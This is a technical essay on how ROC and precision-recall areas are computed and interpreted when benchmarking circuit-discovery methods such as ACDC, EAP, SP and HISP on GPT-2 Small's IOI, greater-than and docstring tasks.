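Suppose a sweep leaves two points on the frontier, (0.01, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). The area comes to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.815, and the corner (1, 1) adds nothing to this sum because 1 − x is zero there. Adding up columns from left to right gives the same total:

- from 0 to 0.01 the height is 0, so the area is 0;
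- from 0.01 to 0.2 the height is 0.5, so the area is 0.095;
- from 0.2 to 1 the height is 0.9, so the area is 0.720.

The corner at (1, 1) still matters, because without it the curve would stop at 0.2 and the area would be only 0.095.

Straight lines between the same points give 0.0025 + 0.133 + 0.760 = 0.896. Optimistic steps, which go up first and then right, give 0.005 + 0.171 + 0.800 = 0.976. The same two circuits can score 0.815 or 0.976 depending on how the experimenter connects the points.

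The areas under the optimistic and pessimistic steps differ by the total area of the rectangles between neighbouring points, and joining the points with straight lines cuts each rectangle in half. The difference shrinks as the number of points grows. It is zero for a full ranking without ties, because every move is either straight up or straight to the right.

| Points between the corners | Pessimistic | Straight | Optimistic |
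|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) | 0.815 | 0.896 | 0.976 |
| (0.13, 0.80), the six-edge circuit in the invented model | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| (0, 0.26), a 68-edge greater-than circuit | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The full ranking in the invented model had an AUROC of 0.88, and the areas computed from its six-edge circuit alone fall both above and below that value. In a real example, the greater-than circuit, ACDC kept 68 edges of GPT-2 Small, and Conmy and colleagues report that earlier researchers had found all of them by hand. If all 68 are also in the 262-edge reference list, the circuit has no false positives and a recall of 68/262 = 0.26, so it would score 0.26 if it were the only circuit on the curve.

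With pessimistic steps, an extra run can raise the area but never lower it, because the run either adds a point to the frontier or leaves the frontier unchanged. The pessimistic area is therefore a lower bound on what a finer sweep would find. Straight lines don't guarantee a lower bound, but an experimenter could achieve the rates along a line, on average, by choosing at random between the two neighbouring circuits. Precision-recall curves need a different method of interpolation because precision does not generally change linearly with recall.

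### Chance is no longer 0.5

The last row of the table shows a side effect of pessimistic steps. When the curve has only its two corner points, a straight line between them gives an area of 0.5, the usual value for guessing, but pessimistic steps give 0.

Random guessing also has a pessimistic area below ½ when the sweep includes circuits between the corners. If a method keeps edges at random, its recall equals its false-positive rate on average. Random circuits with false-positive rates of 0.01 and 0.2 would therefore lie near (0.01, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.2), giving a pessimistic area of 0.19 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.162. With n steps of equal width along the diagonal, the area is ½ − 1/(2n), which is 0.45 for ten steps and 0.495 for a hundred. The chance-level area therefore depends on how many circuits the sweep includes and where they fall on the diagonal.

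This affects how to read very low scores. In a full ranking, an AUROC of 0.16 would mean that the method tends to put reference edges near the bottom, and reversing the ranking would give 0.84. Conmy and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.163 for SP on greater-than with zeros as the replacement values. Either a misleading mask or a sweep with few useful points could produce this score. A reader needs the points themselves, or the area for random circuits of the same sizes, to tell which.

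### Choosing the points with the answers in hand

Conmy and colleagues need the reference circuit to draw the Pareto frontier, since recall and the false-positive rate both depend on that circuit. Someone who runs ACDC on a new task has no reference and cannot tell which thresholds would be on the frontier. The area describes the best circuits in a sweep, and this user may well get one of the others. In the two-edge example, the frontier is the single point (0, 1) and the area is a perfect 1, though one of the two runs returned the wrong edge.

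EAP does not benefit in this way. In a nested sweep like EAP's, a point drops out only if another point lies directly above it or directly to its left, and removing it leaves the pessimistic steps unchanged. A badly ranked edge stays in every larger circuit, whereas methods that search again for each setting can make a mistake at one threshold and avoid it at the next without lowering their score.

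Chance also raises the frontier, especially when the reference circuit is small. Random circuits that keep 10% of the docstring model's edges contain 3.7 of the 37 reference edges on average, but the best of 20 such circuits typically contains about seven, for a recall of 0.19 instead of 0.10. Results from ACDC or SP are not random guesses, but any noise in them also raises the frontier, because it includes only the best results.

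Selecting the best runs raises the area and pessimistic steps lower it, but the two effects need not cancel. Trying more threshold values produces more lucky runs and makes the steps less pessimistic, so a method with 100 runs has an advantage over one with 20. The advantage can grow if a method has two thresholds to vary. Syed and colleagues also tried running EAP first and then ACDC on the surviving edges, with a separate threshold for each. This produces a cloud of points, and a frontier drawn through it would select the best of many more runs.

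### Grids, ties and signs

Even a method that ranks every edge can lose detail if the experimenter samples the ranking too coarsely. For example, a saved file in the code for *Edge Attribution Patching* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) lists the attention heads that attribution patching pruned from the docstring model at 31 equally spaced thresholds from 0.005 to 0.155. These thresholds produce only 13 different lists. Every threshold from 0.06 to 0.08 prunes the same 13 heads because no head has a score in that range, while raising the threshold from 0.025 to 0.03 prunes three more heads at once. Changing k by one at a time would separate those three.

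AutoCircuit's *Measure roc* counts edges. By default it samples a set of circuit sizes, but it can score every size from zero to the whole graph. It adds the two corners automatically. If several edges have the same score, it keeps or prunes them together, so the curve jumps diagonally from one point to the next.

Ties raise the same question as gaps between runs. Pessimistic steps count a tied pair as a loss for the reference edge, optimistic steps count it as a win, and straight lines count it as half a win. Standard statistical software counts half a win. For example, the ROC tool in the scientific software package ToolUniverse calculates the area from a rank statistic that accounts for ties. AutoCircuit's version of ACDC gives the edges of GPT-2 Small at most 21 different scores, so most pairs of edges could be tied. The documentation for AutoCircuit's plotting function, *Roc plot*, describes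 the curve as pessimistic, and the code specifies horizontal-then-vertical lines. But it does so before adding any lines to the figure, so the plots may show straight segments instead.

The sign of a score can matter more than the grid. Some edges, such as those from the negative heads in the IOI circuit, lower the logit difference. A ranking by absolute score puts them near the top if their effect is large, but a signed ranking that favours edges that help the task puts them at the bottom, below thousands of edges that do nothing. The EAP code uses absolute values by default, but its IOI folder has separate result files for absolute and signed scores. Reversing the order in which the activations are subtracted doesn't change absolute scores, as AutoCircuit's *Edge attribution patching* notes, but it reverses a signed ranking and turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A.

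Biologists face the same choice when they score reconstructed gene networks, where a link can activate or inhibit. BLEval, an evaluation program for these networks, ranks links by absolute weight. It also fixes the list of possible links in advance and gives a score of zero to any link missing from a method's output, so it evaluates every method on the same set of links.

ACDC's rule is signed, so it always removes an edge whose removal improves the chosen measure. This is why it lost the negative heads when the measure was logit difference. Conmy and colleagues tried two alternatives. One removed an edge only if the absolute change in the measure was below τ, which did worse on IOI than both KL divergence and plain logit difference. The other removed an edge unless doing so moved the circuit's logit difference much further from the whole model's, but this was unstable. During one run of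 an early version, the logit difference of the shrinking graph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, and whenever it was above the model's value, ACDC discarded components it would otherwise have kept.

### Most of the curve describes large circuits

Conmy and colleagues report in an appendix that runs that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. They did not expect these runs to be very important for circuit discovery, yet most of the points on their Pareto frontiers came from them. People want circuits small enough to study, and a tenth of GPT-2 Small's edges is already about 3,300.

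For IOI, 31,882 edges lie outside the reference. A circuit with 3,292 edges, 10% of the total, has a false-positive rate of at most 3,292 / 31,882 = 0.103, even if all its edges are wrong. The circuits that anyone is likely to study are no larger than this, so they all fall in roughly the leftmost tenth of the ROC plot. Nearly 90% of the plot's width covers only larger circuits.

Small circuits still affect the rest of the curve, because pessimistic steps extend their recall to the right. A circuit at (0.05, 0.8) guarantees an area of at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. But two methods that return the same circuits up to that point can still differ in area by as much as 0.19, if one finds nothing better and the other reaches full recall with only a few more false positives. A researcher who only wanted a small circuit would get the same one from both.

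## Results on the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring circuits

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC, SP and HISP on the three tasks in four setups. The methods optimised either KL divergence or the task's own measure, and replaced activations with either those from corrupted prompts or zeros. The table gives the edge-level areas under the curves, calculated by joining the points on each Pareto frontier with pessimistic steps.

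| Objective | Replacement values | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | corrupted prompt | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| KL divergence | corrupted prompt | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | corrupted prompt | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Task measure | corrupted prompt | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Task measure | corrupted prompt | Greater-than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
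| Task measure | corrupted prompt | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence | zeros | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| KL divergence | zeros | Greater-than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| KL divergence | zeros | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Task measure | zeros | Docstring | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
| Task measure | zeros | Greater-than | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| Task measure | zeros | IOI | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

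In the main setup, which uses KL divergence and corrupted prompts, ACDC has the largest area under the curve on all three tasks. It averages 0.90, against 0.86 for SP and 0.76 for HISP. Its area on each task is also the largest that any method reached in any setup.

The methods rank differently in the other setups. With the task measure and corrupted prompts, SP has the best average (0.82) and ACDC the worst (0.67). With zeros instead of corrupted prompts, HISP has the best average under both objectives. Conmy and colleagues call ACDC the best algorithm overall based on the main setup, but they also say it is not robust, and in their appendix they describe its comparison with SP as mixed.

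Five of HISP's six areas under the curve are identical to three decimal places whether the replacement values are zeros or corrupted activations. One version's formula uses C(x) − C(x′) and the other's uses C(x) alone, so they should usually rank components differently. Conmy and colleagues do not comment on the match. If both sets of runs used the same scores by mistake, the results do not show that HISP is robust to zeros.

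The samples were also small. The IOI experiments used 50 prompts from a single sentence template, and the greater-than experiments used 100 prompts. A difference like that between 0.701 and 0.693 could easily disappear or reverse with other prompts.

### Why the task measure hurts ACDC

When ACDC optimises the task measure instead of KL divergence, its area under the curve falls by 0.39 on greater-than and by 0.28 on IOI, but by only 0.01 on docstring.

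Part of the problem is that a search can over-optimise a task measure. With logit difference as the objective, ACDC keeps widening the gap between the two names' logits even after it exceeds the model's. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, while the whole model averages 4.11. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, so it does not describe the model accurately. KL divergence discourages this because overconfident predictions also differ from the model's.

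The most obvious loss is the two negative heads, in layers 10 and 11, but they account for only about 80 of the 1,041 reference edges, or 8%. These include at most 33 and 36 edges, respectively, from the model's input and earlier MLPs to the heads' query, key and value inputs. The rest link the two heads to other heads, later MLPs and the output. Ranking all of these edges last would lower the score of an otherwise perfect method by about 0.08, much less than the 0.28 that ACDC lost.

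The rest of the loss probably comes from reference edges with very small effects. Before ACDC removes anything, the KL divergence is zero, so removing an edge cannot lower it. ACDC therefore keeps many weak edges if the threshold is low enough. The task measure, however, can move in either direction, and removing an edge with a negligible effect raises it slightly about half the time. ACDC then removes that edge however low the threshold is, which limits the recall it can reach. The pessimistic area cannot exceed the highest recall in the sweep.

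This would also explain why the docstring circuit is barely affected. Its 37 reference edges come from a description of specific connections, while the IOI and greater-than lists contain many MLP edges that Conmy and colleagues added in bulk. Their paper does not report the recall of the largest circuits, so this explanation is an inference.

HISP avoids both problems because it ranks components by absolute score and keeps even the weak edges between the components it selects. Both features suit the IOI reference circuit, where HISP scores 0.836 with logit difference.

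Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC works better on docstring with the task measure, logit difference, although their table gives it a slightly lower area under the curve than KL divergence, 0.972 against 0.982. The circuits suggest how both could be true. With KL divergence and a threshold of 0.095, ACDC returned 34 edges that closely match the reference circuit. Like the reference, this circuit fails at the task, with a logit difference of −1.7 compared with −1.6 for the reference. The 98-edge circuit that ACDC found with logit difference does the task but matches the reference less closely.

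The area under the curve also does not track circuit performance when zeros replace the corrupted activations. At the threshold that had produced the 98-edge circuit, ACDC returned a 177-edge circuit with a logit difference of −2.9, but the area for the whole sweep fell only from 0.972 to 0.929.

### Individual circuits and the areas they belong to

The best-known result in the ACDC paper is the 68-edge greater-than circuit. Earlier researchers had found all 68 edges by hand. The circuit includes all five component types in the published circuit. On average, 68 candidate edges chosen at random would include about 0.5 reference edges.

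This circuit came from a run with the task measure and corrupted prompts, the setup in which ACDC's area on greater-than is 0.461. The two results are consistent, because a circuit this small can cover at most 26% of the reference. Since the area cannot exceed the highest recall, at least one other run recovered 121 or more reference edges. The low area therefore reflects edges that ACDC never found or found only in circuits with many false positives. It is little evidence about the accuracy of ACDC's small circuits.

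The 443-edge IOI circuit shows the opposite pattern. It came from the main setup, where ACDC's area is 0.869, but it includes undocumented heads, such as head 2 in layer 9 and head 11 in layer 11. It can contain at most 443 of the 1,041 reference edges, a recall of 0.43. ACDC could only reach an area of 0.869 if one of its runs recovered at least 905 reference edges, more than twice the size of this circuit, so the area is of little use to someone who wants a circuit of about 443 edges.

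*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models with known circuits. Methods with similar edge AUROCs recovered different numbers of correct edges when the circuits they returned could be no larger than the true circuit.

At a higher threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads on IOI, all of them in the published circuit, and these were enough to do the task. However, that run used a coarser graph that did not separate each head's query, key and value, so it is not a point on the curve that produced the 0.869.

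*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that repeated runs of ACDC on IOI with different random seeds produced substantially different circuits, even at 0.00398, the threshold that gave the 443-edge circuit. A head that one run finds but the published circuit lacks may therefore be a real omission from that circuit, or it may disappear in the next run.

### Edge attribution patching against ACDC

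Syed and colleagues compared EAP, scored at every value of k, with two versions of ACDC, one using the task measure and one using KL divergence. For docstring, they also ranked the edges by their real effects, patching each one in turn, but doing the same on GPT-2 Small would have taken too much compute.

EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence beat it on the third. Syed and colleagues report that EAP had the highest average area and conclude that it outperforms all previous methods.

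EAP beat ACDC on two tasks, which is good evidence that it would also beat SP and HISP on them, although Syed and colleagues did not rerun either method. ACDC with KL divergence had the highest area under the curve on every task in the earlier table, so a method that beats it probably beats the other two. This inference doesn't apply to the third task, where EAP scored below ACDC and could also be below SP or HISP.

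How the curves were drawn may also have helped EAP. If Syed and colleagues used the same pessimistic steps as Conmy and colleagues, the gaps between thresholds lowered ACDC's area under the curve more than EAP's.

The paper's stated conclusion is more modest than its title. It is that EAP is competitive with ACDC at recovering circuits and needs far less computation. EAP's wins on two of the three tasks support that claim well, but they do not show that EAP is more accurate on any given task.

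The k highest-scoring edges also may not form a working circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that this selection often leaves nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which then have to be removed, so they build the circuit with a greedy search instead. An AUROC computed from the raw ranking still counts a reference edge as a true positive when it is disconnected and carries nothing from the input to the output.

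### How poor estimates can give a good ranking

EAP approximates patching, so Syed and colleagues checked how close its scores are to the real effects. On the docstring circuit, the agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The low slope mostly reflects noise, so it does not support that reading by itself. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27 ≈ 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means the estimates and real effects have almost the same spread. If EAP simply doubled every effect, its estimates would have twice the spread and R² would be 1.

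Some edges do have inflated scores. Syed and colleagues moved an edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted and plotted the change in logit difference. For the outliers, the curve started steeply and then flattened. Suppose the change is 0.4t − 0.3t², where t is the fraction of the way to the corrupted value. EAP uses the slope at t = 0 and estimates an effect of 0.4, but the full patch's effect is only 0.1. The other outliers they examined were edges from the input embeddings. They suggest that the curvature could arise because a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input for the model.

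A ranking can survive errors like these. The following invented example has three reference edges and seven others.

| Edge | Real effect of patching | EAP's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference edge 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reference edge 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reference edge 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Each of the seven others | 0 | 0 |

R² is only 0.28, and EAP reverses the order of the three reference edges. But all three rank above the seven other edges, so the AUROC is 1. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute EAP's success to ranking mattering more than accurate magnitudes. More precisely, only the order between reference edges and other edges matters.

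The IOI scores fit this account, at least at the top of the ranking, where only six edges outside the reference had scores beyond ±0.25. The separation is weaker lower down. Syed and colleagues grouped the edges by the head they leave, and the scores for most classes of head were centred near zero. The clear exceptions were edges from the heads that copy the right name, which had mostly negative scores because patching them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative heads, which had mostly positive scores. Both groups can rank near the top because EAP ignores the sign.

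EAP can do well despite poor estimates of edges' effects if it ranks the edges well, but this doesn't explain why it would beat ACDC, which measures those effects directly. The two methods differ in more than accuracy. EAP scores each edge with the rest of the model intact, while ACDC tests each edge after removing others. ACDC also discards edges whose removal improves the metric.

EAP and ACDC can also be combined. Syed and colleagues found that on docstring, running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better pairs of recall and false-positive rate than EAP alone. This makes sense if EAP overestimates the effects of some irrelevant edges, because ACDC can measure their real effects and remove them. ACDC cannot restore a reference edge that EAP has already dropped.

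Syed and colleagues recommend this order for future work, but they tested it on only one small model. Varying two thresholds also produces extra circuits, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Later studies on the same tasks

Later researchers still used these three tasks, but they often changed the reference circuit, the graph or the way of drawing the curve. Their areas under the curve therefore cannot simply be added to the table from Conmy and colleagues.

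*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.97 over the three tasks, higher than both ACDC and EAP. The method splits a head's output into its average over many prompts and the deviation from that average. It then carries the two parts forward through the network separately and measures how much of a later node's activation comes from the deviation. The search starts from the network's output, selects the most relevant heads, then repeats further back with those heads as the new targets.

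Hsu and colleagues scored attention heads, although their results often appear beside edge-level ones. They left MLPs out of their circuits and ran ACDC and EAP on nodes too. Their reference is the set of heads in each published circuit, so neither the reference nor the graph matches the edge-level tests. They swept the share of heads selected in each round from the top 10% to the top 1%, but their account of the sweep does not specify how they joined the points. The 0.97 is therefore not comparable with ACDC's 0.982 on docstring or with any other edge-level area. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of their advantage to negative and backup heads, which their method finds because it ignores the sign of a contribution.

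Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, made ACDC faster by storing most of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32. Storing all of them in 8 bits ruins the search, because ACDC then prunes edges whose effects are too small for that format to represent. Their method, per-attention-head quantisation (PAHQ), therefore keeps the attention head where the tested edge starts at 32 bits. On IOI, it cut ACDC's running time from 99 minutes to 21.

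| Method, with KL divergence | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, as Conmy and colleagues report it | 0.869 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| ACDC, as Wang, Yang and colleagues report it | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| PAHQ | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| ACDC with everything rounded to 8 bits | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The ACDC baseline that Wang, Yang and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with the original. The difference is even larger with the task measure, where their areas are 0.97 on IOI and 0.87 on greater-than, compared with 0.589 and 0.461 in the original. They do not explain the difference, but a general change in scoring is unlikely to be the cause, because their areas for HISP are all within 0.03 of the original ones, and so are those for SP on IOI and greater-than.

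They describe the same interpolation, with pessimistic steps between points on the Pareto frontier, and use 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16. Their graph may differ, since it starts with about 35,000 edges instead of 32,923, and they do not list the reference edges.

The tasks may also differ. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe greater-than as deciding which of two numbers is larger, and docstring as writing documentation for Python functions. Neither description fits the original task. They also use logit difference to measure every task, although the original greater-than measure is a difference in probabilities.

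They also write ACDC's rule with the absolute change in the measure. That version would keep the negative heads, but Conmy and colleagues found that it did worse on IOI, so it does not readily explain the higher area under the curve.

Comparisons within their table are safer than comparisons with the original. PAHQ scores 0.02 to 0.06 lower than their own ACDC runs, a modest loss given its speed. ACDC also beats EAP in five of their six comparisons, all except greater-than with the task measure. This reverses the overall order that Syed and colleagues found, but the unexplained baseline makes it weak evidence against EAP. The EAP in the PAHQ comparison may also differ from Syed and colleagues' method, because its formula as written takes the gradient at the corrupted value. That would let EAP work with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the clean value.

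*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) instead compares circuits of a fixed size. The researchers ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-level version of SP on the same 30 random samples of 100 prompts, for tasks that included IOI and greater-than. They recorded the order in which ACDC pruned edges and used it to extract a circuit of the same size as the reference.

Fixing the circuit's size removes the need for a frontier or interpolation. When the circuit and the reference have the same number of edges, precision equals recall, so one number describes the overlap. The repeated samples show how much the results vary, which a single area under the curve per setup cannot. The comparison still depends on the reference for the circuit's size, which a researcher studying a new task would not know.

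The reference circuit for the same task can differ between papers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which applies ACDC and EAP-IG to IOI and docstring, uses a docstring reference of eight heads with no list of edges. This set includes the two first-layer heads that Conmy and colleagues had dropped as irrelevant. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, also uses the published IOI heads to check its implementations of six discovery methods.

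## Class imbalance and the choice between ROC and precision-recall

A circuit's precision and recall are equal when it has as many edges as the reference, but they can differ widely at other sizes. An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate and doesn't show precision. The false-positive rate can stay low even when a method keeps hundreds of wrong edges, because GPT-2 Small has more than 31,000 edges outside the reference on both IOI and greater-than. Statisticians call such a shortage of positives (here, reference edges) class imbalance, and they disagree about whether it is a reason to replace ROC curves with precision-recall curves.

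### Precision from recall, false-positive rate and prevalence

Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate, π the prevalence and n the number of candidate edges. The reference has πn edges, and the method keeps rπn of them. The other (1 − π)n edges add f(1 − π)n false positives. Precision is the correct edges kept divided by all edges kept, and n cancels:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

In the invented model, the six-edge circuit has r = 0.8, f = 2/15 and π = 0.25. The formula gives a precision of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.67, which matches the direct count.

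Correct edges are much rarer in the three standard tasks. The table shows what a method would keep on each task at a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| Task | Reference edges | Prevalence | Correct edges kept | Wrong edges kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 of 32,923 | 3.2% | 833 | 1,594 | 0.34 |
| Greater-than | 262 of 32,923 | 0.8% | 210 | 1,633 | 0.11 |
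| Docstring | 37 of 1,377 | 2.7% | 30 | 67 | 0.31 |

All three circuits fall at the same point on an ROC plot, close to the top left corner, where a perfect method would be. But on the greater-than task, about eight of every nine edges in the circuit are wrong.

The formula is easier to use as a ratio of correct to wrong edges:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) · π / (1 − π).

Half of the kept edges are correct when r / f equals (1 − π) / π, the number of other edges per reference edge. This number is about 31 for IOI, 36 for docstring and 125 for greater-than. At a recall of 0.8, the false-positive rate must therefore be no higher than 2.6% on IOI, 2.2% on docstring and 0.64% on greater-than for at least half of the kept edges to be correct.

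### Two rankings with the same AUROC

The area under the ROC curve can hide this problem. For example, two methods might each rank all one million candidate edges in a graph, of which 1,000 are correct.

- The delayed ranking puts 9,990 wrong edges at the top, then all 1,000 correct edges, then the remaining wrong ones.
- The split ranking puts 990 correct edges at the top, then all 999,000 wrong edges, then the last 10 correct ones.

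In the delayed ranking, every correct edge has 1% of the wrong edges (9,990 of 999,000) above it. In the split ranking, 1% of the correct edges have every wrong edge above them and the rest have none. Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.99 because each puts the wrong edge above the correct one in 1% of all pairs of a correct and a wrong edge.

The top 1,000 edges include no correct ones in the delayed ranking and 990 in the split ranking, so precision there is 0 and 0.99, respectively. Average precision, which is the mean of the precision just after each correct edge in the ranking, shows a similar gap. For the delayed ranking, it is the mean of i / (9,990 + i) for i from 1 to 1,000, or 0.047. For the split ranking, precision is 1 at each of the first 990 correct edges and about 0.001 at each of the last 10, so the mean is 0.99.

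The delayed ranking could still be the better filter if a slower and more accurate method will check the remaining edges, as when ACDC runs on the edges that EAP kept. Its top 10,990 edges, 1.1% of the graph, include every correct edge, while recovering the last 10 correct edges with the split ranking means keeping almost the whole graph.

At higher prevalence, an AUROC of 0.99 leaves less room for such extremes. Let P be the number of reference edges and N the number of others. If m of the top P edges are wrong, then m reference edges lie further down, and all m · m pairs between the two groups are in the wrong order. An AUROC of 1 − ε allows only εPN such pairs, so m is at most √(εPN), and

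precision in the top P ≥ 1 − √(ε(1 − π) / π).

With ε = 0.01, this guarantees a precision of at least 0.45 on IOI and 0.40 on docstring, but gives no guarantee on greater-than. Guaranteeing that half of the top P edges are correct requires an AUROC of about 0.992 on IOI, 0.993 on docstring and 0.998 on greater-than. None of the edge-level AUROCs in the last section's tables is that high, so they don't establish that those methods have good precision, although they may.

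### The precision-recall curve

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for the same circuits as an ROC curve. A perfect ranking keeps precision at 1 until recall reaches 1. Keeping every edge gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence.

A method that keeps edges at random has r = f on average, which reduces the formula for precision to π. The chance level in a precision-recall plot is therefore a horizontal line at the prevalence, which is 0.032 for IOI, 0.027 for docstring and 0.008 for greater-than. In an ROC plot, the chance level is the diagonal for every task.

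Average precision summarises the curve as

AP = Σ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) pᵢ,

where rᵢ and pᵢ are the recall and precision of circuit i, counting from the smallest circuit to the largest. In a full ranking without ties, recall rises by 1/P at each reference edge and stays level elsewhere, so the sum reduces to the mean used above. When EAP ranked the five reference edges of the invented model 1st, 2nd, 4th, 6th and 11th, the precisions at those edges were 1, 1, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.45. Their mean is 0.77, compared with an AUROC of 0.88.

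In a small graph, the expected average precision of a random ranking is slightly above the prevalence, because ranking a circuit edge near the top by chance raises average precision more than ranking a non-circuit edge there lowers it. On docstring, the expected value is 0.032, compared with a prevalence of 0.027. On IOI, the difference is negligible.

Even the worst ranking has an average precision above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues calculated the minimum in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) by placing every negative above every positive. The minimum area under the precision-recall curve is 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π, which is roughly half the prevalence π when positives are rare. This minimum is 0.016 for IOI and 0.004 for greater-than, but 0.31 when half of the cases are positive.

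The points on a precision-recall curve need more care than those on an ROC curve, because a straight line between them is usually wrong. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, interpolate between the counts of true and false positives and then compute precision from the counts. If circuit A has fewer correct edges than circuit B, each additional correct edge on the way from A to B brings with it

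(FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A)

wrong edges, where TP and FP are the true and false positives of each circuit.

Joining two precision-recall points with a straight line can greatly overstate the area under the curve, as ACDC's 68-edge greater-than circuit shows. If all 68 edges are in the reference list, the circuit has a recall of 0.26 and a precision of 1. Suppose the only other point is the whole graph, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.008. The whole graph has 194 more correct edges and 32,661 wrong ones, or about 168 wrong edges for each additional correct one. The correct curve adds wrong edges at that constant rate, so after ten more correct edges precision is 0.04, while the straight line puts it at 0.95. The area is 0.27 under the correct curve and 0.63 under the straight line. Davis and Goadrich give a more extreme example, in which the straight line produces an area of 0.50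 instead of 0.031.

Average precision is a sum that applies the larger circuit's precision to the whole gain in recall between two circuits, rather than joining the points with a straight line. This gives 0.265 in the greater-than example. The result is slightly too low when precision falls from the smaller circuit to the larger, and slightly too high when it rises.

### When the two plots agree

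Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a fixed set of positives and negatives, one curve dominates another (is at least as high everywhere) in an ROC plot exactly when it does so in a precision-recall plot. The proof compares the curves at equal recall, where both methods have kept the same number of reference edges. The method with the lower false-positive rate has kept fewer wrong edges, so its precision is higher, and the converse also holds.

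If EAP's ROC curve were above ACDC's at every point, a precision-recall plot could not reverse the result. The two plots can rank methods differently only if the curves cross, as they do for the delayed and split rankings. Davis and Goadrich give a case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which one method has an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the other has 0.875 and 0.038. Readers can't tell from AUROCs alone whether two curves cross, so they need the curves themselves to check whether the method with the higher AUROC would also do better on precision.

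### Drawing the curve from separate runs

Separate runs of ACDC or SP do not share a single ranking of edges, but each run still has a recall and a precision. The table shows four invented runs on the docstring graph, which has 37 reference edges and 1,340 others.

| Run | Correct edges kept | Wrong edges kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
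| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 35 | 265 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

To draw the best curve that such points allow, Davis and Goadrich plot them in ROC space, take their convex hull (the tightest line that bends only downwards and has no point above it), and convert the hull back to precision and recall with the interpolation described above. This method works whether or not the circuits are nested.

All four runs are on the Pareto frontier, because every run with more correct edges also has more wrong ones. But run 2 is not on the hull, because the straight line from run 1 to run 3 passes above it. An experimenter who picks run 3 a third of the time and run 1 otherwise keeps 22 correct edges on average, the same as run 2, but only 11.3 wrong ones instead of 20. Precision calculated from these averages is 0.66, compared with 0.52 for run 2.

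The area under the resulting precision-recall curve is 0.67, compared with 0.95 under the ROC hull. Joining the hull points with straight lines in precision-recall space would give 0.71, and the sum for average precision over all four runs gives 0.62. A paper that reports average precision for ACDC or SP therefore needs to explain how it joined the runs, as it does for AUROC.

Davis and Goadrich warn against choosing the hull on the test data, because that amounts to using the test labels to build a new classifier. They recommend choosing thresholds on separate tuning data and then scoring them on the test set. For circuits, this could mean choosing ACDC's thresholds on one task with a known circuit and scoring them on another, though a threshold that suits one task may be far too strict or too loose for the other.

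### The case for precision-recall curves

*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues that people misread ROC plots when positives are rare. The paper reports simulations of classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. The ROC curves were the same in both settings. At one point on one of these curves, the classifier finds 500 positives with a false-positive rate of 0.16, which gives 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision therefore drops from about three quarters to about one quarter.

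Their simulation also included two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which ranked many more positives near the top. The two classifiers had different areas under the precision-recall curve.

They found a similar pattern in real data from tests of five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 such genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%, the same as for greater-than. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, compared with 0.772 for MiRFinder, but its precision-recall area was 0.054, about half of MiRFinder's 0.106. A biologist who read only the AUROCs would probably choose RNAmicro and expect most of its top candidates to be real.

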